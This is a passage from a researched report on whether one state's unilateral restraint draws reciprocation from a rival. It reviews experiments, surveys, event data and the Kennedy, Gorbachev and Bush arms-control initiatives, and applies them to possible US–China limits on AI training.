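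Kydd's model did much worse at predicting how often cooperation would succeed, even though Yoder and Haynes had deliberately chosen favourable conditions. In 14 of their 18 combinations of trust and stakes, the model predicted that every pair of benign players would cooperate in the second round. The actual success rate across all levels of trust peaked at just over 40%, when the first round mattered 0.6 times as much as the second. With trust at two thirds, it peaked at 54%.

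When trust was one third, benign pairs failed to cooperate 60–80% of the time even at intermediate stakes. Two of those stakes, 0.8 and 1, were well within the range of 0.67 to 2.00 in which the model predicts that a first step should reveal both players' types. The failure rate overstates individual reluctance, because one refusal was enough to make a pair fail. If two players decide independently and each defects 37% of the time, the pair fails 60% of the time. But a state that restrains itself alone is in the same position, because its rival's refusal is enough to prevent cooperation even if its own intentions are good.

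Yoder and Haynes identified the conditions in which a benign player who knew how others actually behaved should have taken the risk of cooperating in the first round. In those conditions, benign players still defected 43.4% of the time. With trust at two thirds and stakes of 0.6, cooperating first earned an average of $0.91 over the game, compared with $0.65 for defecting.

Some of this caution came from misjudging other people. Yoder and Haynes looked at conditions where benign players should have cooperated at the start, and compared those who did with those who defected. After seeing the other player cooperate, the cooperators raised their trust by an average of 25 percentage points and the defectors by 19. The cooperators then guessed the other player's type correctly 79% of the time, compared with 65% for the defectors.

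Yoder and Haynes conclude that Kydd's sceptics are wrong about what rational states must do but partly right about how people behave. Some players assumed the worst while others facing the same odds did not, so the situation alone cannot explain their pessimism. A well-chosen first move may therefore fail with one set of foreign officials and succeed with their successors. Experience did not help, because players behaved much the same late in a session as at the start.

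### From students to governments

Yoder and Haynes argue that using students strengthens part of their case. If policymakers reason better than undergraduates, they should be at least as likely to follow Kydd's logic, so the finding that stakes matter in the predicted direction should apply to them too. By the same argument, policymakers might cooperate more often than the students did, so the low success rates are a less reliable guide to how policymakers would behave. Yoder and Haynes doubt the difference would be large, since their players included students from a highly ranked economics programme.

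But officials may differ from students in other ways. Yoder and Haynes cite research by Mintz, Redd and Vedlitz, who found that military officers were less willing than students to do nothing and gathered less information before deciding. A defence ministry with those habits might respond to an ambiguous pause in AI training before finding out whether the pause was real.

Governments also decide as groups. Lindskold and Collins found that GRIT worked as well with groups as with individuals, and Keiffer and Deutsch found no significant difference between single players and teams of three. But the members of those groups shared one task and an interest in the result, whereas parts of a government may gain from the race. Horowitz warned that unilateral initiatives could frighten workers whose jobs depended on making weapons. AI companies and their investors could resist a restriction for similar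 reasons, and a rival's companies could lobby against matching it.

The GRIT experiments also show only how people respond to a state that follows Osgood's plan, not whether any state could follow it. The conciliator was a script that kept to its announcements however often people exploited it. A government would have to do the same through elections, accusations of weakness and crises elsewhere.

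In the laboratory, players usually see exactly what the other side chose, and in Yoder and Haynes's experiment they also knew the true odds of facing a benign partner. Officials have to estimate those odds from disputed intelligence. Ghidoni and Suetens's second players always saw the choice they were answering, whereas a rival state may be unable to tell whether a training run has stopped. The gain of about 40 percentage points from moving in turn depends on the second player seeing the first move.

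Clark and Sefton found that people reciprocate less as the cost rises, which suggests that games played for a few dollars overstate how often governments would reciprocate when military power is at stake. But the games also leave out a reason for restraint, because no player could suffer a shared catastrophe by competing. That risk might matter a great deal to a government afraid of losing control of AI.

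A player who loses a round of these games can also retaliate in the next with the same options as before. But a state that pauses AI training while its rival continues could, while waiting for a response, lose some of the ability to retaliate that Osgood advised first movers to keep.

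## Survey experiments and statistics on how rivals reply

In a survey experiment, researchers describe a foreign government's act to a large sample of adults, vary one detail at random and compare the answers. Students in a laboratory game usually know nothing about the other player, but survey respondents can draw on opinions they already hold about a rival, as Americans do about China. However, respondents do not make foreign policy and lose nothing if they misjudge a rival. Statistics on what governments actually did to each other avoid both problems, but researchers cannot assign governments' behaviour at random, so causes are harder to identify.

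### The same signal, read differently

In Kydd's model, a costly step means the same thing to everyone who sees it. Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun (2019), in *The Price of Peace*, doubted this and ran two survey experiments on the American public about the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. They found that people tended to accept information that fitted their general outlook and dismiss the rest. The people most likely to revise their beliefs were those who needed reassurance least, so costly signals pushed Americans further apart in their views.

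Some of this could happen without any bias. Suppose a benign state is twice as likely as a hostile one to take a certain step. A rational observer who had put the probability that the state is benign at 0.6 should raise it to 0.75, and a sceptic who had put it at 0.2 should raise it to 0.33. The sceptic's estimate rises almost as much as the trusting observer's. Motivated reasoning is a bigger obstacle because it may keep the sceptic's estimate from rising at all.

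This matters if sceptics can block a reply. Suppose half the ministers in a cabinet start with trust of 0.6 in the first mover and half with 0.2. If the step raises the first group to 0.8 and leaves the second unchanged, average trust rises from 0.4 to 0.5, which is enough for restraint in Kydd's second round. But the ministers who were too distrustful to cooperate before the step still are.

Americans also seem to judge friendly and hostile acts by different standards. In *Quick on the Draw*, a survey experiment on how they interpret military moves, respondents took the mobilisation of a small part of a foreign army as credible evidence of aggression, but did not see the removal of even a large part as conciliatory. If people read AI policy in the same way, a rival's public might overlook a year of restraint but treat one resumed training run as hostile. Osgood's small steps would be especially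 easy to overlook.

### Hawks and doves as first movers

A leader's reputation affects how people interpret a concession, and the effect at home differs from the effect abroad. According to an American saying, only Richard Nixon, a fierce anti-communist, could have gone to China. Mattes and Weeks (2019), in *Hawks, Doves, and Peace*, tested the idea in survey experiments and found that hawks, leaders known for favouring confrontation, were better placed at home than doves to begin reconciling with an enemy. When a hawk makes peace, voters can infer that the policy is sound and that the leader is more moderate than they thought.

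Foreigners may instead suspect a trick. Researchers tested this in two survey experiments in the United States in April and May 2021, with 2,389 and 2,186 respondents. They described a Russian president in 2027 who announced he was closing military bases in the Arctic. They randomly varied whether he was known for preferring military or diplomatic solutions, and how many bases he closed. Respondents then said whether the American president should build more Arctic bases, keep the same number or close some.

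In one experiment's scenario, the United States was the stronger power in the Arctic, with nine bases to Russia's seven, and the Russian president closed either one base or five. Americans were significantly more willing to reciprocate when he was a dove than when he was a hawk, regardless of how many bases he closed. They also generally considered hawks less sincere than doves who made the same gesture.

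The other experiment reversed the balance, giving Russia nine bases and the United States seven. When Russia closed one base and still had more than the United States, Americans strongly opposed closing any of their own, whatever the Russian president's reputation. When Russia closed seven, leaving it with fewer, a dovish president again had an advantage over a hawkish one. A larger gesture did not narrow the gap between hawk and dove in either experiment, although the researchers had expected it to.

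A president who had promised to win the AI race might therefore find it easier to persuade Americans to accept a pause but harder to persuade the Chinese, and a larger concession might not remove their suspicion. The result for the weaker side also fits the race models, in which the lagging state is less certain to reciprocate. However, both experiments asked Americans about Russian bases, and Chinese respondents might weigh a leader's reputation differently.

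### How Americans and Chinese see each other

*Perspective Taking and the Security Dilemma* (Kertzer, Brutger and Quek, 2024) reports a survey experiment in China and the United States on how far ordinary people overlook the other side's fear, a way of thinking that produces security dilemmas. The experiment found evidence of this thinking, especially among Chinese respondents. It may therefore be harder to get China to reciprocate an American restriction than a survey of Americans alone would suggest.

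Kertzer and his co-authors found that considering the other side's perspective, as diplomats often recommend, significantly changed which policies people preferred, but it often led to escalation instead of cooperation. The effect depended on what people already believed. Someone who imagines how Beijing sees an American restriction might conclude that Chinese leaders are frightened and need reassurance, or that they see weakness and will exploit it.

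*Perspective Taking Through Partisan Eyes* reports a more hopeful result. Casler and Groves encouraged some of 4,788 American respondents to empathise with China or India on climate change or nuclear issues. Empathy increased support for international cooperation, mainly among people weakly attached to a political party. The two results are compatible if the effect depends on the issue. An AI limit may prompt different thoughts if a government presents it as protection against a shared accident rather than as a military concession.

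Abbe (2026) considers perspective taking necessary in competition with China but warns that it is prone to bias. American observers tend to assume others see things as they do, while Chinese observers tend to have asymmetric, adversarial perceptions. Simply asking officials to imagine the other side's view may therefore amplify a conflict. Abbe recommends building a workforce with the mental flexibility to understand and anticipate Chinese decisions.

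How the first mover describes its step may also affect the reply. On HKU's *Faculty members* page, the political scientist Kai Quek summarises an experiment from the US-China trade war. Certain ways of describing de-escalation made it look like a victory and reduced the damage to the Chinese government's public support. But when the United States used the same descriptions, it could undermine the Chinese government's effort, even if the United States was the one backing down. An American president who announced an AI cap as a triumph over China might please voters at home and make it harder for Beijing to adopt the same cap.

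### Would voters support going first?

A state that moves first needs its own public to tolerate restraint before its rival responds. Climate policy offers some evidence on this, because one country's emissions cuts also help countries that do nothing. In *Conditional Cooperation and Climate Change* (2014), Dustin Tingley and Michael Tomz surveyed people in the United States and 25 other countries. They found little enthusiasm for reducing fossil-fuel use if and only if other countries did the same. People were more willing to punish polluters in other ways, such as economic sanctions or public shaming, especially if the polluters were breaking a treaty.

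The matching pledge may therefore be less popular with the public than its appeal in game theory suggests. But voters who reject strict matching on climate might still insist on it for AI, where a rival's gain is more threatening.

Polls about AI regulation do not settle whether the public would support going first. In a 2025 Gallup survey, about four in five American adults wanted to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if the rules slowed development. But respondents did not have to say what they would want if China did not follow. Some may have assumed that China would slow down too, and others may not have thought about China at all.

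To measure support for moving first, a pollster would have to offer at least three choices: limit AI whatever China does, limit it only if China does, or don't limit it. The pollster would also have to specify the limit, since someone might support testing chatbots before release whatever China does but accept a cap on training runs only if China adopts one too. If 80% of people favoured limits, but half of them only if China did the same, only 40% would back a unilateral initiative. A government that relied on the 80% could lose its majority once opponents pointed out that China had not limited its own AI.

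Officials can make the opposite mistake. *Elite Misperceptions in Foreign Policy* (Kertzer, Busby and colleagues, 2026) compared seven pairs of surveys taken between 2004 and 2024, covering 4,852 foreign policy elites and 13,687 members of the American public. The elites consistently thought the public was more isolationist than it was. They also underestimated how much endorsements by international organisations affected public opinion. An American government might therefore reject a reciprocal commitment because it expects more opposition at home than it would face.

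### From respondents to officials

Ordinary citizens in survey experiments may not respond as presidents and generals would. *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior* (Kertzer 2022) compared 162 pairs of experimental results from political elites and the general public, and concluded that political scientists exaggerate how differently the two groups make decisions. Many differences in their attitudes reflect who belongs to each group rather than special expertise. The comparisons make it less likely that officials would respond completely differently from the public, though they do not show how Chinese Communist Party leaders would respond.

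In an experiment with members of the Israeli parliament, Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon (2018) found that tying hands and sinking costs both affected the members' judgements of a country's resolve. How credible they found a signal varied with their general views on foreign policy, but not with their military or political experience. However, resolve means willingness to stand firm, and a signal that convinces people a state will fight may not convince them that it will cooperate.

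Groups may be harder to persuade than individuals. In a large group experiment, Wayne, Mukaigawara and colleagues (2025) found that groups began with a higher estimate of an adversary's resolve and revised their beliefs less after new information. Earlier group experiments found that discussion did not significantly reduce biases such as reactive devaluation, the tendency to think less of a proposal because an opponent made it. A committee that already considers China hostile might therefore discount a Chinese restriction as readily as its individual members would.

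Jost, Kertzer and colleagues (2024) studied 2,685 foreign policy deliberations between American presidents and their advisers from 1947 to 1988, using machine learning to estimate how hawkish 1,134 decision-makers were. Presidents chose more confrontational policies when hawks dominated the debate, even after the researchers accounted for the president's own views. A rival's reply to a first step may therefore also depend on which advisers are taking part at the time, which the first mover can hardly control.

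A state that moves first can give its rival time to think before replying. In *Shooting from the Hip*, Rathbun, Pomeroy and Kertzer combine a time-pressure experiment, a survey, an analysis of Cold War texts and a case study of Ronald Reagan. They find that people thinking intuitively favour retaliation and standing firm, while people thinking carefully tend to favour diplomacy. An AI restriction that expires after a few weeks might therefore push the rival's leaders to decide intuitively, making them less likely to show restraint.

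### Counting acts of conflict and cooperation

Researchers can study what governments do by turning years of diplomatic news into numbers. They list each reported act by one state towards another, such as a threat, a trade agreement or a troop withdrawal, and score it on a scale from conflict to cooperation. The scores for each day, week or month form a time series. Three countries produce six series, because American acts towards China are recorded separately from Chinese acts towards the United States.

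Joshua Goldstein and John Freeman used this approach in *Three-Way Street* (1990), a study of the United States, the Soviet Union and China during the Cold War. They estimated how each country's behavior depended on its own past behavior and on the others'. They found that the powers tended to respond to one another in kind, but each also tended to keep behaving as it had before. A friendly act could therefore draw a real response that was hard to notice against a long record of hostility.

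An invented example shows how such estimates trace a reply over time. Suppose Soviet conduct each month equals half its level in the previous month plus a fifth of the previous month's American conduct. A single American gesture worth 10 points raises Soviet conduct by 2 points the next month, 1 the month after and 0.5 the month after that, and the effect almost disappears within half a year. If the United States instead adds 10 points every month, Soviet conduct rises by 2, then 3, then 3.5, and levels off at 4. The Soviet government is equally responsive in both cases, but in the second each new reply adds to what remains of the earlier ones. This is a statistical argument for Osgood's advice to continue making gestures.

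One government's act can follow another's without being a reply to it. Suppose an AI accident frightens both Washington and Beijing. Washington restricts large training runs in March, and Beijing does so in May because its officials needed longer to draft the rules. This would look like a Chinese response in the data, even if Beijing would have acted anyway. Researchers can add the accident to their model, but they cannot easily measure how much it frightened each government.

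Private talks usually preceded cooperation in Bunn and Holloway's cases. This creates a similar problem, because what looks in public like a first move and a reply may be an exchange that both sides had already agreed to. Governments also choose when to move first, and presumably prefer moments when they expect a reply. A high rate of replies in the past would then overstate the chance of a reply in a more hostile period.

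Event data can also miss real replies, such as when a rival cancels an escalation that nobody knew it was planning. If a Chinese company quietly postponed a training run after an American pause, the delay would not appear in the news.

### Three signals that did not predict disputes

*How Leaders Assess Intentions Under Uncertainty* (Fuhrmann 2015), a conference paper on nuclear programmes, shows how much a shared cause can matter. Fuhrmann studied countries that had at least one plant for enriching uranium or reprocessing plutonium but had not openly tested a bomb. Such plants can make reactor fuel or weapons material, so other governments have to guess their purpose. He reasoned that neighbours and major powers would threaten or attack these countries less often if they believed the programmes were peaceful.

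Fuhrmann studied three costly signals using data from 1945 to 2000. A leader or minister could publicly promise to build nuclear weapons, which risks sanctions or attack and should therefore suggest hostile intentions. A country could ratify the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which requires most members to forgo nuclear weapons and accept inspections. Or it could invest heavily in nuclear power, which gives it a peaceful reason to make nuclear fuel.

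In simple comparisons, all three signals worked as expected. Countries were about twice as likely to become targets of military disputes after promising to build a bomb. Those that had ratified the treaty were about 40% less likely, and those that had invested heavily in nuclear power nearly 30% less likely. But a country in a peaceful region may find it easy to join a treaty and also have few enemies. When Fuhrmann controlled for differences in power, distance, trade, democracy and past conflict, none of the three had a statistically significant effect.

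He took this as evidence that costly signals may be less effective than many scholars assume. The estimates are too imprecise to show that such signals have no effect. With the controls, ratifying the treaty lowers the odds of becoming a target by about 6%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a 45% reduction to a 60% increase. The 40% reduction in the simple comparison is inside that range. The controls may also hide part of a real effect, because they include disputes in the previous five years. If a country joined the treaty ten years ago and its neighbours have threatened it less ever since, some of the treaty's benefit will show up as an effect of the country's recent peaceful record instead.

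Fuhrmann also looked only at cases in which a government attacked another country's nuclear facilities or seriously considered doing so. There were 40 such cases outside the Second World War, counting each pair of countries once per year, and his first model left out 21 of them. In a wider sample that restored some of those 21, treaty members had about 81% lower odds of being a target, but even that estimate was not statistically significant because there were so few cases.

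The leader's past was a better predictor. Countries with nuclear plants were 67% more likely to become targets if their leader had once taken part in a rebellion, though this difference disappeared among established rivals. Fuhrmann's explanation is that foreign governments see former rebels as aggressive and inclined to take risks. Americans judged the fictional Russian presidents in a similar way.

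None of this measures reciprocation directly. A government that believes its neighbour's promise may stop threatening it and still decline to restrict itself. To find out whether one restriction caused another, researchers need to know what officials in the second country wanted before the first country acted, and how they discussed that action afterwards. William Rose's 1988 book on American unilateral arms-control initiatives compared historical cases instead of coding thousands of daily acts. Such comparisons cover far fewer events, but researchers can sometimes learn from archives and memoirs whether a government was responding to its rival or had already decided what to do.

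## Arms-control initiatives that were answered

Writers who favour moving first often cite three cases: John F. Kennedy's halt to atmospheric nuclear tests in 1963, Mikhail Gorbachev's concessions between 1987 and 1989, and George H. W. Bush's withdrawal of short-range nuclear weapons, which began in September 1991. Each time, the rival gave something in return. It is hard to tell whether the initiative caused the reply, because the rival always had its own reasons to act.

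### Kennedy and atmospheric tests, 1963

In *American University Commencement*, a speech given in Washington on 10 June, Kennedy (1963) declared that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere "so long as other states do not do so". The pledge took effect at once. He also announced that he, Nikita Khrushchev and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, had agreed to hold talks in Moscow on a ban on all nuclear tests, which gave Khrushchev a ready-made way to respond.

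Kennedy's appeal to Americans to re-examine their own attitude towards the Soviet Union resembles Osgood's thinking, but his argument that even the most hostile nations keep obligations that serve their own interests is closer to Schelling's. The White House hid the text of the speech from the Pentagon and the State Department until the last moment in case they tried to stop it, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *TWE Remembers JFK's Strategy of Peace Speech*.

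The United States gave up almost nothing by making the pledge that summer, because it had finished its last series of atmospheric tests the previous November and could still test underground. A long halt would have meant giving up more. The Joint Chiefs of Staff assessed a treaty of the same scope in the State Department's *Unsigned Memorandum to McNamara, July 16* (1963). They expected to lose tests of very large weapons, of missile defences, and of the effects of electromagnetic pulse on missile silos. They thought the Soviet Union would lose less because it probably already knew more about very large explosions. Kennedy could have cancelled his pledge in another speech, but the Chiefs feared that leaving a treaty would require proof of cheating strong enough to satisfy world opinion.

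Each side could verify most of the other's restraint from outside its territory, since atmospheric explosions scatter debris that aircraft can collect far away. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) relates that experts from both blocs concluded in 1958 that a network of 170 control posts would detect atmospheric tests down to one kiloton. Nobody built that network, and the Joint Chiefs believed the Soviet Union could hide an occasional test of up to 20 kilotons at high altitude over the remote southern hemisphere. They also mentioned American evidence of Soviet atmospheric tests in June 1963, the month of Kennedy's pledge. Published lists of Soviet tests show none that year, so this was probably a false alarm. A more suspicious president might have taken the evidence as a Soviet refusal to reciprocate and ended his own restraint within weeks.

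The Soviet press reprinted the whole speech in Russian, which the Mary Ferrell Foundation's *American University Speech* calls unprecedented. Five days after the speech, according to the Clinton St. Quarterly, Khrushchev ordered a halt to strategic bomber production. The two governments agreed on a direct communications link, the "hotline", within ten days of the speech. On 2 July Khrushchev offered a treaty banning all tests except those underground. Negotiators initialled the Limited Test Ban Treaty on 25 July, and the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed it on 5 August, eight weeks after the speech.

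Kennedy influenced some of these replies more than others. Khrushchev gave up little by stopping bomber production when missiles were replacing bombers. Kennedy had mentioned the hotline in his speech as an existing proposal, so diplomats were already working on it. Only the treaty required Khrushchev to accept something he had been refusing.

The sociologist Amitai Etzioni treated these months as a real-life trial of graduated steps, and his *The Kennedy Experiment* (1970) gave the episode its usual name. Other exchanges followed the test ban, including an American decision in October to sell wheat to the Soviet Union. Matthew Bunn, writing for the Belfer Center, also lists reciprocal cuts in defence budgets, front-line troops in Central Europe and the production of nuclear weapons material. Some of these exchanges came after Lyndon Johnson succeeded Kennedy.

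Etzioni thought the thaw stalled in the autumn partly because it had worked too well. In his view, quoted in the Clinton St. Quarterly, Soviet leaders began offering initiatives of their own, so Washington had to reciprocate or spoil the new mood. West Germany was objecting more and more bitterly, Western hopes were high, and Kennedy seemed unwilling to go further as an election year approached. A government that moves first may therefore need to decide in advance how far it would follow a rival that responds eagerly.

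Kennedy may not have intended an experiment. Bunn says Kennedy was familiar with Osgood's book. But McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, said in the 1980s that he had only recently heard of GRIT and that Kennedy had planned no initiatives beyond the speech. Both men could be right, since Kennedy may have known of the book when Bundy didn't. If Bundy was right about the plans, the episode is evidence of what can follow one well-timed gesture, but much weaker evidence of what would follow the long series Osgood proposed.

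The first rival explanation is that the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had frightened both leaders, but that fear does not explain the timing. American University's *JFK's AU Speech* (2013) recounts that Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy that December that the time had come to end nuclear tests "once and for all". Norman Cousins, an American editor, carried messages between them, according to American University's *Norman Cousins*. Yet in April 1963 Khrushchev still gave a new British and American test-ban proposal a discouraging reception, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*.

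The long negotiations explain more. The two sides had been arguing over a test ban since 1958, and Burr and Montford show how narrow the main dispute had become. Khrushchev suggested two or three inspections a year on Soviet soil, while Kennedy was willing to consider five or six if the two sides could agree on how the inspectors would work, which they could not. A ban that left out underground tests needed no inspectors, and the United States had already suggested one in 1959, 1961 and 1962. *Test-Ban Talks in Moscow Agreed*, a press report in Papers Past, records that the *New York Herald Tribune* wrote in June 1963 that Washington and London would now settle even for an unpoliced ban of this kind. Khrushchev could have learned that from a newspaper without any signal of American goodwill.

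Khrushchev also had a motive unrelated to Kennedy's intentions. China was preparing to test its first nuclear bomb, and its quarrel with the Soviet Union was worsening. Averell Harriman, the American negotiator, believed that Khrushchev wanted the treaty to isolate Beijing. This explanation fits the timing of the treaty better than the Cuban missile crisis does, because a Chinese delegation was holding hostile talks with Soviet leaders at about the time Harriman was in Moscow.

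Finally, the armed forces on both sides could keep developing weapons underground. The Joint Chiefs called the treaty militarily disadvantageous in July but accepted it once the White House met their conditions on further testing and better monitoring. Burr and Montford conclude that the treaty helped both arsenals develop by making underground tests routine. Some of those tests later released radioactive material that crossed borders, and the two governments kept possible breaches from the public by mutual understanding, according to the National Security Archive (2013).

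Kennedy's speech probably hastened an agreement that both governments were already close to wanting. Burr and Montford say that the secret messages and then the speech "broke the ice". According to the State Department's *Editorial Note*, Khrushchev told Harriman on 26 July that the speech was the best statement by any president since Roosevelt. The negotiators had initialled the treaty the day before, so he had good reason to be gracious, and he went on to urge Kennedy to strengthen the positions he had taken. This evidence does not show that the pledge on atmospheric tests mattered more to Khrushchev than the tone of the speech.

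### Gorbachev's concessions, 1987–1989

Kennedy gave up tests that his country was not then conducting. Gorbachev gave up missiles, troops and territory that the Soviet Union held.

In 1987 Mikhail Gorbachev accepted the "zero option" that Ronald Reagan had proposed in 1981, under which neither country would keep any land-based intermediate-range missiles. He also dropped his demand that, in return, the United States limit its missile-defence programme. The resulting treaty was a negotiated but unequal exchange, in which the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846.

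In February 1988 Gorbachev announced a timetable for leaving Afghanistan, where the Soviet Union had about 100,000 troops. The last of them left a year later. At the United Nations on 7 December 1988, he promised to cut the Soviet armed forces by 500,000 within two years, whatever the West did. Six tank divisions would be withdrawn from East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary and disbanded, removing 50,000 troops and 5,000 tanks. Altogether, Soviet forces in Europe would lose 10,000 tanks, 8,500 artillery pieces and 800 combat aircraft.

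These cuts did not leave the Soviet Union open to attack. By NATO's count, the Warsaw Pact had about 51,500 tanks in Europe and NATO had about 16,400, so the Pact would still have had two and a half times as many after losing 10,000. The cuts also left the Soviet nuclear deterrent intact. Gorbachev took a larger risk with his own generals and allies. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, chief of the general staff, left his post at the time of the UN speech, and in 1989 Gorbachev let communist governments across Eastern Europe fall without using the Soviet troops still there to stop it.

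Western governments could watch nearly all of this. The missile treaty gave American inspectors access to Soviet bases, reporters filmed the first tanks leaving Hungary in April 1989, and satellites could follow whole divisions. The types of forces withdrawn also mattered. Gorbachev had promised to remove assault-landing troops and bridging equipment, which an army needs to attack across rivers, so Western analysts could judge both the size of the cuts and their effect on a possible invasion.

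American officials changed their minds about the Soviet Union at different times. Gorbachev halted Soviet nuclear tests and missile deployments in 1985, with little effect. *Do States Play Signaling Games?* (Walsh 2007) summarises Kydd's study of American opinion, which used statements by politicians, commentators and newspaper editorials. Kydd found that gestures that required little sacrifice hardly changed beliefs. Trust grew among both conservatives and liberals after Gorbachev accepted the zero option, withdrew from Afghanistan, cut his conventional forces and tolerated the revolutions in Eastern Europe.

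Reagan had changed his view of the Soviet Union by May 1988, when he told a reporter in Moscow that his description of an "evil empire" belonged to another time. That year's election then replaced officials whom Gorbachev had persuaded with a more doubtful Bush administration. In January 1989, six weeks after the UN speech, Bush's national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, said on television that the Cold War was not over and that Gorbachev might be trying to divide the Western alliance. The new administration spent months reviewing its policy.

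Bush gave his first major response on 29 May 1989, nearly six months after the UN speech, when he proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union each station no more than 275,000 troops in Europe outside Soviet territory. The Americans would have withdrawn about 30,000 troops and the Soviets about 325,000, a larger cut than the one the Soviets had already announced unilaterally. In November 1990 the two alliances signed a treaty on conventional forces that limited each to 20,000 tanks.

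The other replies were uneven. In Afghanistan, the United States kept the right to arm the rebels for as long as Moscow armed the government, so the Soviet withdrawal did not end the proxy war. Walsh notes that Washington was enthusiastic about political cooperation and agreed to reshape NATO to reassure the Soviet Union, but offered only small amounts of economic aid, which arguably mattered more to Moscow. He argues that a model treating a country as a single player cannot explain this, because greater trust should have produced both political and economic concessions. He says instead that the Republican president and the Democratic Congress agreed on political cooperation but not on aid, and Bush could block what Congress wanted. Repeated costly signals can bring hawks and doves closer together in their beliefs about a rival, but they do not change who pays for the reply.

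A simpler explanation than Kydd's is that the Soviet Union cut its forces because it could no longer afford them. American intelligence put its military spending at 15% of national output or more, and economic growth had almost stopped. If this explanation is right, a hostile leader might have made the same cuts to gain time. Suppose American officials had initially thought the Soviet leadership 30% likely to be benign, and a benign leadership 90% likely to act as Gorbachev did. If they thought a hostile leadership in the same economic trouble was 50% likely to act that way, his conduct should have raised their estimate that the leadership was benign to only 44%, compared with 79% if they thought a hostile leadership was 10% likely to do so.

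Economic decline explains why Gorbachev needed to save money better than it explains what he chose to give up. Disbanding units far from the front would also have saved money. A leader who was only short of funds had less reason to remove the forces best suited to an attack, or to let allied governments collapse while his army was still in their countries. Decline can explain why Moscow made concessions, and Kydd's signalling model explains why Americans came to see them as more than a temporary pause in the rivalry.

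The effect of domestic change is harder to separate from that of signalling. Gorbachev and his advisers had come to think about security differently, and he was freeing political prisoners and preparing contested elections. Those changes might have led Americans to trust him more even without any cut in tanks. Reagan had softened before the UN speech, which gives this explanation some support. But Scowcroft remained doubtful in early 1989, when Soviet domestic reform was well advanced, and the Bush administration became much warmer after Gorbachev had allowed Eastern Europe to leave Soviet control.

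*Getting Your Message Across* (Bowen 2021) combines the domestic and signalling accounts. Bowen argues that officials believe a reassuring signal when the foreign leader risks his own political position to send it, by acting against the army or another powerful group at home. They find a signal that burdens only the population less convincing. He used archives to study nine Soviet attempts at reassurance, and classes the American assessment of the 1988 cuts as correct and four of the other assessments as incorrect. By this reasoning, a Chinese or American leader who limited AI over the open objections of the armed forces would be easier to believe than one whose generals were content with the limits.

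### The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, 1991–1992

In August 1991 Soviet hardliners tried to overthrow Gorbachev. The coup failed, but the Soviet Union began to break up with thousands of short-range, or tactical, nuclear weapons spread across several of its republics. Bush wanted them under central control while that was still possible. On 27 September he announced on television that the United States would cut its own tactical weapons and asked the Soviet Union to respond in kind. Gorbachev replied on 5 October with promises of his own. Boris Yeltsin, president of the newly independent Russia, added to them on 29 January 1992, the day after Bush announced further cuts to American programmes.

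| Weapons | Bush, September 1991 | Gorbachev, October 1991 | Yeltsin, January 1992 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artillery shells and short-range land missiles | Destroy all, about 2,150 warheads | Destroy all, and nuclear mines too | Confirmed Gorbachev's promise |
| Tactical weapons on ships and attack submarines | Withdraw all, destroy many | Withdraw all, destroy some | Destroy a third |
| Air-defence warheads | No promise | Move to central storage, destroy some | Destroy half |
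| Tactical bombs for aircraft | Keep some in Europe | Offered a mutual withdrawal from front-line units | Destroy half |
| Strategic bombers | Take off alert | Take off alert | Stop building heavy bombers |
| Long-range land missiles | Take 450 off alert | Take 503 off alert | Reported about 600 off alert, including submarine missiles |

The United States gave up little by making these promises. With Germany reunited, most of the targets within range of the short-range missiles and artillery were in countries that the United States no longer wanted to threaten. The Pentagon already intended to retire the 450 long-range missiles, which were old. The United States kept its other strategic forces, as well as some bombs in Europe, so it would have been safe even if Moscow had done nothing in return.

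Neither side could verify much of what the other did. Satellites could confirm that bombers no longer stood ready on runways, and sailors and dockworkers might notice changes aboard ships. But nuclear artillery shells are small, and outsiders could not count the shells entering a storage bunker or confirm that they had been dismantled. The two governments did not agree to inspections or exchange complete figures.

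Gorbachev nevertheless replied eight days later. He matched Bush's main categories almost item by item and went further by promising to halt nuclear tests for one year and cut the armed forces by 700,000. By May 1992 Russia had brought home the tactical weapons from the other former Soviet republics, and in July the United States reported that it had finished withdrawing its own from ships and from land bases abroad.

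The informal method made this speed possible. Negotiators had taken nine years to produce START I, the strategic arms treaty that Bush and Gorbachev signed in July 1991. They had to define every weapon, settle how to count it and agree on inspections, and legislatures then had to approve the treaty. In September each president decided for himself what to give up. They did not need to prove that an artillery shell was worth an air-defence warhead, so they avoided the long dispute over terms that Fearon's bargaining model predicts. Bush also kept the preparation to a small group and finished it within weeks, which left little time for objections to form.

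Moving quickly left the pledges hard to verify, and this became a bigger problem over time. Yeltsin promised to destroy fractions of several stockpiles, but nobody outside Russia knew the totals. Estimates of the Soviet tactical arsenal in 1991 ranged from about 12,000 warheads to more than 20,000, so if Russia destroyed 10,000, it could have had 2,000 left or over 10,000. In 2004 an American official said that Russia had not entirely kept its promises. The Russian foreign ministry answered that they had been gestures of goodwill and not obligations. Without an agreed text or inspection records, neither country could prove whether Russia had done what it promised.

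Soviet leaders had strong reasons to act even without Bush's example. They were as worried as he was about losing control of warheads in the republics, and they had begun moving some back to Russia before his speech. In the race models, this is close to the case where each state gains from its own restraint whatever the other does. Still, Bush's announcement seems to have shaped the timing and contents of the Soviet list, since Gorbachev followed it so soon and so closely. The announcement also gave Gorbachev an answer to generals who might otherwise have asked why the Soviet Union alone was giving up weapons.

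An AI incident that alarmed both Washington and Beijing could create a similar opportunity for the two leaders to order matching restrictions within days. The 1991 exchange suggests that they should use the goodwill to agree on baseline figures soon afterwards. Bush and Gorbachev were trying to keep old weapons away from thieves and breakaway armies. Cheating by either would have done the other little immediate harm, but a secretly continued training run could do much more.

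### What the answered cases share

Each of these leaders had been in contact with the rival government before acting. Kennedy had private messengers and an agreed date for talks, Gorbachev had met Reagan repeatedly, and Bush spoke to Gorbachev and Yeltsin by telephone before his broadcast. This fits Bunn and Holloway's finding that talks usually preceded cooperation.

The first movers could also wait safely for a reply, because all three leaders kept a nuclear arsenal that could survive an attack and none made the central military balance depend on a reply. Kennedy did not restrict underground testing, and Bush left limits on most strategic weapons to treaties. Gorbachev risked the most and waited longest for a substantial reply. A ban on AI control of nuclear launches fits this pattern better than a full pause in AI training.

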